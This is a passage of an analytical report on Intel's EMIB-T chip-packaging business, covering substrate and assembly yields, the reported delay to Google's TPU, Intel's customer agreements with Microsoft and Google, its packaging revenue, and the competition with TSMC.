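| 90% | EMIB-T assembly, most likely | Test builds | Wccftech, interpreted by Kuo |
| About 50% | Substrates | Initial target, August | MoneyDJ, on Unimicron |
| 45–50% | Substrates | Current yield, October | Jeff Pu |
| 98% | CoWoS assembly, most likely | Volume production | TSMC |

Pu's estimate is close to the target Unimicron was reportedly pursuing two months earlier. The supplier seems to be nearing its first goal for a difficult new product rather than suddenly failing.

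These percentages aren't directly comparable, because a bad substrate wastes much less money than a bad package. Suppose a $500 substrate carries $6,300 of processor dies and HBM, the figure from the earlier Rubin example, and inspection catches every bad substrate before any chips go on.

| Substrate yield | Assembly yield | Substrates lost per good package | Chips lost per good package |
|---|---|---|---|
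| 50% | 98% | $520 | $129 |
| 98% | 50% | $520 | $6,300 |
| 47.5% | 90% | $670 | $700 |

In the first two rows, 49% of the substrates end up in working packages, but the losses in the second row cost about ten times as much. The third row combines Kuo's 90% yield with 47.5%, the middle of Pu's range. The losses at the 90% yield cost slightly more than those at the 47.5% yield.

The closest match for TSMC's 98% yield in volume production is Intel's 90% in test builds. On these assumptions, Intel would lose about $570 more in chips per good package than TSMC. Wasted substrates could add several hundred dollars to that gap. Bernstein estimated EMIB's cost advantage at only about $700, so little or none of it would remain unless that estimate already allowed for poor yields.

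A low substrate yield can also lower the assembly yield. If inspection misses one in 20 bad substrates, then at a 50% substrate yield about 4.8% of the substrates that pass are bad, and even perfect assembly would yield only about 95%. At a 90% substrate yield, only about 0.6% of the substrates that pass would be bad. Intel will therefore find it hard to match TSMC's 98% yield until its suppliers improve.

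### From 90% to 98%

Kuo considered 90% a good result, partly because Intel has already mass-produced ordinary EMIB. But he warned that going from 90% to 98% is far harder than reaching 90% in the first place.

To raise its yield from 90% to 98%, Intel would have to cut bad packages from ten in 100 to two. If a package had 16 chips and placement were the only source of failure, each placement would have to succeed 99.87% of the time instead of 99.34%. Early in a project, engineers can often gain many points by fixing one large fault, such as a wrong oven temperature. The last few points tend to be lost to many rare faults with different causes, and a factory may have to build thousands of packages before each fault appears often enough to trace.

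Test builds are usually too small for that, and they also leave the yield uncertain. If Intel had built 50 packages and 45 had worked, for example, the true yield could plausibly be from 79% to 96%. The reports don't give the number Intel built.

Spare connections could raise yield. At Intel's December 4 briefing, Seok-Hee Lee said the company develops repair algorithms with its customers, according to 권 (2026), in *HBM 3사 검증 마친 인텔…AI 대응 첨단 패키징 강화*. A repair algorithm finds a broken line and sends its signal through a spare one. If each of the 2,048 data lines on an HBM4 stack had a one in 100,000 chance of failing, about 78% of packages with 12 stacks would have no broken line. If each stack could replace one line, more than 99.7% of packages would work. This calculation assumes isolated faults, and a few spares would not be enough if warpage opened a whole row of joints.

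### Why large substrates are hard

Intel's 120-millimetre package has 2.25 times the area of the previous 80-millimetre class. It uses 20 or more bridges instead of 12, according to 권, who covered the same briefing for the Korean site inews24. If defects occur at random and equally often per square centimetre, a process that yields 50% at 120 millimetres would yield about 73% at 80. A panel that fits 36 of the smaller substrates or 16 of the larger ones would then produce about 26 good small ones or eight good large ones.

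At the same curvature, a package's warpage, or the height of its bow, increases with the square of its width. MediaTek's 85-millimetre CoWoS package bowed by 198 micrometres at room temperature. With the same curvature, a 120-millimetre package would bow by about 0.4 millimetres and a 240-millimetre one by about 1.6. EMIB-T has a different structure, so its actual warpage will differ, but the increase with width is why engineers can't simply scale up a package that works.

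Ahmad and colleagues saw severe warpage on Intel's 240-millimetre sample, which shows that Intel had not solved the problem at the largest size it is planning. The result is weak evidence about the yield of the 120-millimetre package, which has a quarter of the area. *인텔, 'EMIB-T' 내년 양산 본격화...메모리 빅3와 검증 완료* (장, 2026) reports that Intel now says it has developed a way to control warpage at 14 reticles, but Intel gave no measurements.

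The manufacturer also has to align each layer of the substrate with the one below, but the substrate shrinks and stretches during processing. If it shrinks by 0.02% more than expected, a pad at the edge of a 120-millimetre substrate ends up 12 micrometres out of place relative to the centre. At 240 millimetres the error is 24 micrometres, and the finest pads Intel has validated are only about 36 micrometres apart. Ahmad and colleagues expect alignment, handling and the patterning of whole panels to become major limits at the largest sizes, and report that Intel is evaluating more advanced lithography to keep the layers aligned.

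### The reported delay to Google's next TPU

The October reports of a yield problem concerned Google's next tensor processing unit (TPU), usually called TPU v9. TPUs are AI processors that Google designs for its own data centres and has begun to sell. Analysts expect TPU v9 to use EMIB-T, and MediaTek is designing part of the chip.

In the October 13 note that gave the substrate yield, Pu also reported that the design of Core A, one part of the chip, was running about three weeks late, probably because of a redesign. MediaTek would have to change its own parts, Core B and the input/output circuits, to match. Pu still expected samples in November but moved the forecast for the first tape-out (the handover of a finished design for manufacture) to January 2027. The production version would tape out in the second quarter, and shipments might slip to the first quarter of 2028.

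金融界 quotes Pu linking the three-week delay to the redesign and discussing substrate yield separately, but the article's introduction attributes the delay to substrate yield. The next day, 格隆汇's *供应链调查：谷歌TPU v9进度略有延迟* (2026) gave both causes.

The reports then diverged further. Chang (2026), in *Microsoft Maia 300 leads 2nm race, TSMC's US strategy shifts*, put a "yield challenge" for EMIB-T in the headline and mentioned delays to Google's TPU in the summary. Liu (2026), in *MediaTek's Google TPU v9 faces potential delay over glass substrate yields*, blamed glass substrates in the headline but a revised chip design in the opening sentence. The other reports refer to EMIB substrates without mentioning glass. Taiwan's Commercial Times attributed the delay to design revisions alone, according to EconoTimes' *MediaTek-Linked Google TPU v9 Project May Ship in First Quarter of 2028* (2026). It cited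 institutional investors and gave the same three weeks and later dates as Pu, so it probably drew on Pu's note and isn't independent confirmation.

The redesign and the substrate problem could still be connected. Designers sometimes change a chip to make it easier to package, as Nvidia was rumoured to have done with Blackwell. But Pu did not say that Google had done this.

Whether the TPU is late depends on which earlier date it is compared with. In May Pu expected Google's TPU v8e in the second half of 2027. Kuo used that name for the chip code-named Humufish, the same code name that appears in Pu's October note on TPU v9. The first quarter of 2028 is later than Pu's May forecast, but three weeks alone would explain the delay only if the chip had been due in December. MediaTek had already given 2028 as the start of mass production for its second data-centre chip by early August, according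 to DIGITIMES's *英特爾EMIB良率達標 聯發科第2代ASIC產品2028準時量產* (2026).

Liu (2026) reports in *MediaTek pins second ASIC project and customer to 2028* that MediaTek's chief executive, Rick Tsai, and chief financial officer, David Ku, addressed the rumours about delays and EMIB yields on the company's late-October earnings call. MediaTek said its major customer's second-generation project remained on track for mass production in the first quarter of 2028. Trade reports identify that customer as Google.

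In August MediaTek had also described EMIB's yield as very good, without giving a number. That is consistent with a 45–50% substrate yield if MediaTek meant assembly yield. It also had a commercial reason to reassure investors. In November it hired Navid Shahriari, a former Intel executive vice president with long packaging experience, according to 三立新聞網's *聯發科強攻AI先進封裝！重金挖角英特爾退休老將 出任資深副總*. The appointment suggests that MediaTek expects packaging to need senior attention, though it doesn't show that the TPU is in trouble.

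None of the October reports carries a reply from Google or Intel. Intel did discuss substrate yield in December.

### The briefing of December 4

Intel told reporters in Asia that it had begun the first production batches of a package about 120 millimetres on a side. It also said that its first EMIB-T customer had completed a tape-out and that it planned to increase production during 2027. GeekRadar, drawing on reports by the South Korean outlets MoneyToday and ChosunBiz, notes that Intel did not name the customer or disclose what share of the packages work.

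Lee said that the substrate yield was ahead of Intel's target for the end of the year and that there were no serious reliability problems. 李 describes the remark as being about product yield, but the two South Korean reporters who covered it, including 장, wrote "substrate yield", which is more likely to be what Lee said. Customers can learn little from the statement without knowing the target. If it was 50%, the same as Unimicron's, Intel's suppliers could beat it and still throw away four substrates in ten.

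Lee also said Intel was the only company to have started production at nine reticles. This doesn't contradict Wei's October remark that nobody else could make five-reticle packages in volume, because first batches are far from volume production. The two companies also measure reticles differently.

Intel's customer may not be Google. Pu expected the TPU's first tape-out in January 2027, but Intel's customer had finished a tape-out by December 4. Either Intel is starting with another company's chip, Google has moved its schedule earlier, or Pu and Intel mean different tape-outs, since the package and the processor each have their own design.

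Intel plans to use HBM from Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, and validating memory from all three matters more for volume than for yield. Because HBM is so scarce, a customer who can choose between three suppliers before fixing a design is less likely to end up with finished processors and no memory. Lee, a former chief executive of SK hynix, led the development of two HBM generations there before joining Intel in June.

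Intel also pointed out that it has shipped more than 150 million units using EMIB-M and Foveros, its method of stacking chips on top of one another, and that it gave foundry customers more than 20 test packages in 2026. This is good evidence that Intel can run packaging lines at scale, but weaker evidence about EMIB-T, because the shipment total combines two technologies and includes none of the new 120-millimetre packages.

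### Plants in New Mexico, Malaysia and South Korea

Intel develops and runs its advanced packaging from Rio Rancho, New Mexico, which 이데일리's *인텔, '피자처럼 굽는' 차세대 반도체 포장 기술로 AI 시장 공략* (2026) describes as its base for both EMIB and Foveros. Most of the newly announced expansion is in Penang, Malaysia, where construction of an advanced packaging plant is 99% complete. The first phase began operating in 2026, and Intel plans an official opening in January 2027.

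Intel will spend about $2.7 billion, or about $1.35 billion a year, on equipment and automation in Penang over 2027 and 2028. The money is for EMIB and for Foveros Direct, a finer form of chip stacking. TSMC's 2026 budget for packaging and related items is roughly four to nine times Intel's annual figure, though TSMC's budget covers more than packaging and Intel's covers only one site. Still, Intel appears to be building a second source for some customers, with a much smaller operation than TSMC's.

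Much of that spending will take time to increase output. If Intel waits seven to nine months for its machines, as TSMC does, equipment ordered in January 2027 will arrive between August and October, and engineers will then have to install and test it. Intel can still increase production during 2027 with the tools it already has, but the new spending will mostly help in 2028.

Intel's plants in Malaysia may already be handling HBM. In August TrendForce relayed a report that about $1.3 billion of HBM had gone to Malaysia, compared with less than $3 billion to Taiwan. At Epoch AI's price for the memory in a B200, $1.3 billion would buy enough for about 450,000 accelerators. Analysts inferred that Intel was packaging the HBM because they believe no other company in Malaysia can attach it at scale. But shipment data can't show what happened to the memory after it arrived. Intel had not started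 EMIB-T production then, so any accelerators it packaged must have used another method.

Amkor is preparing to do EMIB work in South Korea. Intel said in December that the project was on schedule, but gave no capacity or start date. Amkor could add assembly lines without Intel building another plant. ASE, which has also offered to assemble and test EMIB-T packages, says it can buy the substrates itself. Neither arrangement would help much if a shortage of good substrates were limiting production.

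### Enough good substrates

Unimicron has customer commitments and is working with two Japanese suppliers to mass-produce EMIB-T substrates in 2027. It is also expanding production of other high-end substrates for AI processors, many of which will be used in TSMC's packages. So Intel will depend partly on companies that also serve its rival's customers.

Substrate yield matters for an order as large as the one Google has reportedly placed. *Google reportedly books Intel for packaging more than 3 million TPUs* (James, 2026) reports that the order covers more than 3 million TPUs in 2028, or about 250,000 a month. That is about a seventh of the 5.5-reticle packages TSMC could make each month from 200,000 wafers. If each TPU needs one 120-millimetre package and Intel's assembly yield is 90%, Intel's suppliers would have to deliver about 278,000 good substrates a month.

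| Substrate yield | Good substrates per panel | Panels needed each month |
|---|---|---|
| 47.5% | 7.6 | 36,500 |
| 70% | 11.2 | 24,800 |
| 90% | 14.4 | 19,300 |

At Pu's October yield, suppliers would need almost twice as many panels as at 90%. They could compensate by building more production lines, but those take time and need the same materials as CoWoS substrates, which are competing for them. Google's actual package may well be smaller, which would reduce the number of panels needed but not the benefit of a better yield.

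At a 90% assembly yield, Intel would scrap about 333,000 sets of chips to deliver 3 million good packages, compared with about 61,000 at 98%. HBM is in short supply, so Google might not be able to replace the scrapped memory at any price. It therefore has good reason to want a higher assembly yield before sending Intel its full volume.

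## Which packaging orders has Intel won, and why?

By early December 2026, Microsoft was the only company that had publicly agreed to use Intel's packaging for its own chips, and neither side had said how many chips the agreement covers. Trade publications report that Intel has won a potentially much larger order from Google for 2028. The claim that Intel was already packaging TSMC's overflow in the summer rests on indirect evidence. Analysts mostly attribute Intel's gains to TSMC's lack of capacity, and none of these customers has publicly cited TSMC's yields as a reason.

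| Customer | Intel's work | Evidence | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Future Azure chips, using EMIB | Confirmed: joint announcement | No date given |
| Unnamed customer | A 120-millimetre EMIB-T package | Confirmed by Intel alone | First batches in 2026, more in 2027 |
| Google, with MediaTek | More than 3 million TPUs | Reported, with some support from MediaTek | 2028 |
| Amazon | Unnamed chips | Reported talks | Unknown |
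| Meta and Nvidia | Unknown | Reported interest | Unknown |
| Customers shared with TSMC | Overflow packaging in Malaysia | Inferred from HBM shipments and unnamed sources | Summer 2026 |

### Microsoft's agreement

Microsoft (2026) and Intel (2026) announced their deal on November 18. Intel will use EMIB to package chips that Microsoft designs for its Azure cloud service. It will also supply Xeon server processors for several years, including the next generation, Diamond Rapids. Nkosi (2026) reports in *Microsoft and Intel to co-design faster Azure cloud servers for AI* that the companies will also work together on memory expansion, database backups and security.

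Microsoft and Intel gave no contract value, quantity or expected revenue for their packaging deal, according to 金融界's *微软与英特尔达成长期合作，Azure自研芯片将采用EMIB封装* (2026). They also didn't name a chip or say whether Microsoft would move any existing packaging work to Intel.

The agreement may not involve HBM. The headline of 财联社's *微软扩大与英特尔合作 自研AI芯片首度引入EMIB封装* (2026) refers to AI chips, but the companies' phrase, "Azure first-party silicon", is broader and could include Microsoft's general-purpose server processors, which don't need HBM. Nkosi and 金融界 both write about EMIB in general, without mentioning EMIB-T, the version for HBM4.

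Microsoft's first two Maia AI accelerators, Maia 100 and Maia 200, use TSMC's CoWoS-S. Maia 300, which came out in October, combines several dies, and TSMC makes the compute die on its N2P process. A later Maia would be an obvious candidate for Intel's EMIB, and TSMC could still make its compute dies.

Microsoft is the first company to commit publicly to EMIB, according to *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer* (Shilov, 2026). In August, Shah had written that Intel's chances depended on winning partners such as Google or MediaTek. Microsoft's commitment helps in the same way, because other customers can see that a large, careful buyer has examined the process and accepted the risk. It is much weaker evidence of how many packages Intel will sell.

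Microsoft might also be the unnamed customer whose 120-millimetre package Intel described on December 4, sixteen days later, but the only evidence for this is the timing.

### Google, MediaTek and Amazon

Google has a confirmed agreement with Intel for products other than packaging. In April 2026 it committed to using future Xeon processors and to customizing Intel's infrastructure processing units, which handle networking, security and storage, according to Bloomberg's *Intel Wins Google Promise to Keep Using Xeon in Data Centers* (2026). That same month, Tom's Hardware's *Intel reportedly in talks with Google and Amazon over advanced packaging* described separate packaging talks.

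The figure of more than 3 million TPUs in 2028 comes from a June report by James. Kuo had linked EMIB-T to Humufish, one of Google's TPUs, in May. Neither Google nor Intel has announced the order. The best support for the order comes from MediaTek, which is designing part of the chip and has answered investors' questions about EMIB's yield. MediaTek would have little reason to defend EMIB if its main data-centre project didn't use it. Its comments make Intel's involvement likely but don't support any particular number of packages.

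Reports about MediaTek and reports about Google probably describe the same packages, so they shouldn't count as two orders. MediaTek's connection with Intel is older, however. TrendForce's *Intel’s EMIB Reportedly Gains Traction with AI ASIC, Smartphone Clients* (2025) cited a March 2025 EE Times report that named MediaTek and Amazon Web Services among the chip designers using Intel's foundry.

There is less evidence about the other companies. TrendForce wrote that Apple and Qualcomm were recruiting engineers with EMIB experience, which suggests they were studying the technology. It reported in May 2026 that EMIB was gaining ground at Meta. Press reports have also linked Nvidia with Intel's packaging, but Nvidia's main products depend on CoWoS and it has not announced a move.

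A rumoured order may not lead to a sale. An earlier Tom's Hardware report, *Intel Foundry secures contract to build Microsoft's Maia 2 next-gen AI processor*, relayed a claim that Intel would make a Maia chip on its 18A or 18A-P process. But TSMC made Maia 200 and the compute die of Maia 300. Intel may still make a later Maia, but so far that contract can't be counted as won.

### SK hynix's tests

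James also reported in June that SK hynix was testing EMIB for use with HBM. These tests aren't an order for Intel. SK hynix sells memory to the companies whose processors Intel hopes to package, so it needs to know that its stacks will survive the process and still run at full speed.

The tests matter because a customer can't use Intel's packaging for an accelerator until it can get HBM that works with it. Intel said in December that it had validated memory from all three major makers, so SK hynix's tests presumably went well, though Intel published no results. Validation removes an obstacle for every customer, but it doesn't show that any of them has placed an order, since a memory maker has good reason to test its product with a new packaging method before orders arrive.

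### Overflow work in Malaysia

The August reports of overflow work in Malaysia came from Taiwan's Economic Daily News. Its sources said Intel was supporting major customers it shares with TSMC, according to TrendForce. Analysts saw the $1.3 billion of HBM shipped to Malaysia, compared with less than $3 billion shipped to Taiwan, as evidence of this because they believe only Intel can attach HBM at scale in Malaysia.

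If both figures cover the same period, Malaysia received at least 30% of the combined total. That seems far more than a company would need before starting EMIB-T production. A customer preparing for production in 2027 might have bought memory early because HBM was so scarce, or the stacks might have passed through Malaysia for storage or testing on the way to another country. If the numbers come from customs records, they may also include other kinds of memory. TrendForce does not give the period or source of the data, so it is hard to choose between these explanations.

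It is also unclear which Intel plant could have handled so much HBM by August. In April, Tom's Hardware wrote that the new Penang complex would begin its first phase of assembly and testing later in the year, so it would probably have been too new to handle that volume. Intel has assembled chips in Malaysia for decades and could have used an older site, but the reports don't identify one.

The shipment data also fit poorly with the idea that TSMC sent Intel work because its own lines were full. A customer can't switch a finished CoWoS design to EMIB without new masks and a new substrate. Work sent at short notice would most likely be the last steps, such as soldering finished modules to substrates and testing them. By then TSMC would already have attached the HBM in Taiwan, so there would be no reason to ship loose stacks to Malaysia.

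If Intel was attaching the HBM itself, the customer must have designed its chip for Intel's process long before the shortage of August 2026, so the shortage would have had little to do with its decision. Intel would then be a planned second source, which is a more important win than a few months of overflow orders.

### Revenue, backlog and the promised billions

In July, Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, told investors that the company had a "growing EMIB-T backlog", meaning orders it had accepted but not yet filled, and that customers would increase production in 2027. *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* (Tan and Zinsner, 2026) does not name the customers or give the backlog's value.

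Intel's foundry earned $293 million from outside customers in the second quarter, according to David Zinsner, Intel's chief financial officer. That was about 5% of the foundry's $5.8 billion in revenue, and the rest came from Intel's own product groups. The $293 million includes wafers and other work, so packaging brought in less. TSMC earned about $4 billion from packaging in the same quarter, nearly 14 times the $293 million.

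The latest results, from October 29, show little change. The foundry's revenue rose to $6.7 billion, according to *Intel’s Q3’26 financial results* (Blackwood, 2026). Intel subtracted $6.3 billion of sales between its own divisions from the company total. If nearly all of those were foundry sales, outside customers paid the foundry about $400 million, or between $300 million and $500 million allowing for rounding. The foundry lost $1.9 billion in the quarter, and *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss* (Hsiao, 2026) described its work on outside customers' programmes as unfinished.

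Neither Blackwood nor *Intel's CEO Is 'Disappointed' It Couldn't Meet 'Strong' CPU Demand* (Martin, 2026) reports packaging revenue or a total for signed commitments from the October results. Martin reports Tan as saying that an industry-wide shortage of advanced organic substrates for EMIB was limiting Intel's output. Tan was referring to Intel's own Xeon processors, which use ordinary EMIB. But outside customers will need similar substrates, so Intel may have to split a scarce supply between those customers and its own most profitable products. Microsoft has agreed to take both Xeons and EMIB packages, and a substrate shortage could delay either.

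In spring 2026, Zinsner said that Intel was close to packaging deals worth billions of dollars a year. By July, he described packaging as one of several "multibillion-dollar annual revenue opportunities" in "the not-too-distant future". The report of Google's order came in June and Microsoft's announcement in November, but neither included a value. Intel has therefore not publicly shown that it closed a deal of the size Zinsner described. It may have closed one privately, since chip companies often keep their suppliers' names secret, and the growing backlog is consistent with that.

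Low revenue in 2026 is also consistent with Zinsner's statement, because Intel would earn little from a contract signed in the spring until production began in 2027 or 2028.

Google's order might not be worth billions on its own. Bernstein's estimates imply that an EMIB package costs roughly $200 to $300, versus $900 to $1,000 for CoWoS. The table applies both ranges to the reported volume and to the 450,000 accelerators that the Malaysian HBM could have supplied.

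| Packages | At $200–300 each | At $900–1,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| 3 million (Google's reported order for 2028) | $600–900 million | $2.7–3.0 billion |
| 450,000 (Malaysian HBM) | $90–135 million | $405–450 million |

At the lower price, Intel would need several orders like Google's to earn billions of dollars a year. At the higher price, Google's order alone would be enough, but Google would save little or nothing compared with CoWoS. Intel's price is unknown and may fall between the two.

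The same figures allow a rough check of the Malaysian story. Intel's third-quarter outside revenue could easily have included $90 million to $135 million for packaging, but it could have included $405 million to $450 million only if Intel sold almost nothing else to outside customers. A large overflow business at CoWoS prices is therefore unlikely, though the check is weak because Intel might have received the HBM in one quarter and delivered the packages in another.

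### Why customers might choose Intel

Customers have said very little about their reasons, and most of the explanations in circulation come from Intel, analysts or unnamed sources.

| Customer | Reason the customer has given | Reasons others suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Combining packaging, computing, memory and security | TSMC's capacity, cost, flexibility |
| Google | None | CoWoS sold out, cost |
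| MediaTek | None for the choice, but it calls EMIB's yield very good | Google's requirements, TSMC's capacity |
| Amazon | None | TSMC's capacity, US location |

In Microsoft's public explanation, Saurabh Dighe, who runs Azure's systems and architecture group, said customers need infrastructure suited to their workloads and that Intel brings together several technologies that help to build it. He mentioned neither TSMC nor yield in the statement, which Nkosi quotes. Naga Chandrasekaran, the head of Intel's foundry, gave more specific benefits: freedom to combine different types of chips, manufacturing at scale, and better performance for the cost. Because he was speaking for the supplier, Microsoft may or may not share his reasons.

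Futurum Group's analysis *Azure’s AMD Partnership Expands* argues that TSMC's capacity limits how quickly Microsoft can expand production of its own chips. Intel's packaging could relieve that limit if Microsoft is short of CoWoS, but not if it is short of TSMC's wafers. The analysis refers only to capacity in general.

Microsoft may also have wanted Xeons. Intel couldn't meet demand for server processors in 2026, and the agreement gives Microsoft several years of supply, according to Telecompaper's *Microsoft, Intel boost partnership to advance Azure infrastructure*. A promise to use EMIB would have been easy for Microsoft to offer in return, particularly if it came without a minimum quantity. Neither company has described the deal as an exchange, so this is speculation, but Microsoft may not have signed the agreement solely because of Intel's packaging.

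James explains Google's choice by pointing to CoWoS lines that are sold out through 2027, and he calls EMIB the only credible second source. The reported order is for 2028, when TSMC may have more capacity. A shortage could still have driven the choice, because Google had to pick a packaging method long before production and couldn't be sure the shortage would end on time. Google may also have wanted a second supplier to reduce its dependence on TSMC, whether or not TSMC was full.

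Price is a plausible second reason for Google. It uses most of its TPUs itself and orders them in large numbers, so saving $700 on each of 3 million packages would save it $2.1 billion, though poor yield could cancel much of that. Package size is harder to judge as a reason because Google hasn't published the size of its package. Intel's packages, which hold nine reticles of silicon, would attract a designer whose chips don't fit on TSMC's 5.5-reticle interposer, but TSMC plans a 9.5-reticle version for 2027, a year before the reported order.

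Intel advertises US packaging as one of its main selling points, alongside lower cost. According to TrendForce's 2025 article, Taiwan's Commercial Times considers New Mexico a natural place to package wafers from TSMC's Arizona plants. This makes practical sense because some of those wafers now go to Taiwan for packaging. But Intel's newest large packaging plant is in Malaysia, and Amkor is preparing EMIB lines in South Korea. A US location can explain an order only if the customer asked Intel to do the work there, and none of these customers has said that it did.

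Customers could also choose Intel to combine dies from different foundries in one package, such as a compute die from TSMC and an input/output die from Intel. In 2025 TrendForce reported that chipmakers thought Intel could package dies made by TSMC. That ability alone gives a customer using only TSMC dies no reason to prefer Intel, because TSMC can package them itself. Neither the Microsoft announcement nor the reports about Google describe a product that combines dies from different foundries.

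Intel has long cited its available capacity as a reason to use its packaging. In March 2025 Gardner said that much of the packaging shortage came from customers being locked into TSMC's technology, and that Intel wasn't constrained in the same way. That argument had weakened by October 2026, when Tan was telling investors that a lack of EMIB substrates was holding back Intel's own processors. Intel may have room on its assembly lines but too few substrates to fill them.

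There is least support for the explanation that customers turned to Intel because of TSMC's packaging yields. Customers haven't publicly blamed those yields, but they might keep quiet because they still depend on TSMC for wafers. The reported yields are stronger evidence against this explanation, because Intel's are lower than TSMC's. A company might accept lower yields to get packages at all, or to get cheaper ones later, but moving to EMIB-T in 2026 would have made little sense as a way to reduce scrap.

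### What TSMC stands to gain or lose

TSMC can profit from Intel's packaging as long as its own packaging lines are full, which is why Wei has welcomed rival packagers. By Epoch AI's figures, the B200's processor dies cost $900 and its packaging costs $1,100. Suppose a customer doesn't order the dies because it can't get a CoWoS slot. If Intel offers to package them, TSMC sells an extra $900 of wafers and loses no packaging revenue, because another customer is already using the slot.

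Once TSMC has spare packaging lines, it loses $1,100 of packaging work per accelerator when a customer uses Intel, though the customer still buys $900 of dies from TSMC. On 3 million accelerators with the B200's costs, TSMC would gain $2.7 billion from Intel's help while its own packaging lines are full, but lose $3.3 billion once it has spare lines. TPUs have different costs, and these figures are revenue, not profit, but the example shows why TSMC might welcome Intel's help in 2026 and resent it in 2028.

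If wafers are the tighter limit, TSMC gains nothing from Intel's packaging, because it would sell every advanced wafer it could make anyway. More packaging would only affect which customers could use those wafers.

Packaging orders could also lead customers to have Intel make their chips, which would threaten a much larger part of TSMC's business. A designer who uses EMIB has to share plans with Intel's engineers, learn Intel's design rules and test the results. That work makes it easier to have Intel make a smaller die in the next product while TSMC still makes the main processor. If the small die works, the designer might trust Intel with a larger one. Intel encourages this by selling wafers, packaging and design services together.

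Microsoft's history gives this theory little support so far. Microsoft agreed in 2024 to have Intel make a custom chip, according to Silicon UK's *Intel Signs Microsoft As Foundry Customer*. The EMIB packaging agreement came well after that. The earlier deal helped Intel win more work from Microsoft, but that work was packaging, and TSMC kept the orders for the compute dies in Microsoft's AI accelerators.

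According to Blackwood, Intel's October earnings release also did not name a new outside customer that would use 14A, its next major manufacturing process, in high volume. Tan had told investors in July that talks with such customers were going well and that Intel was committed to volume production on 14A in 2028. Google's TPUs would reach Intel's packaging lines that year, so even a customer pleased with EMIB-T would probably not move a major processor to Intel until after that.
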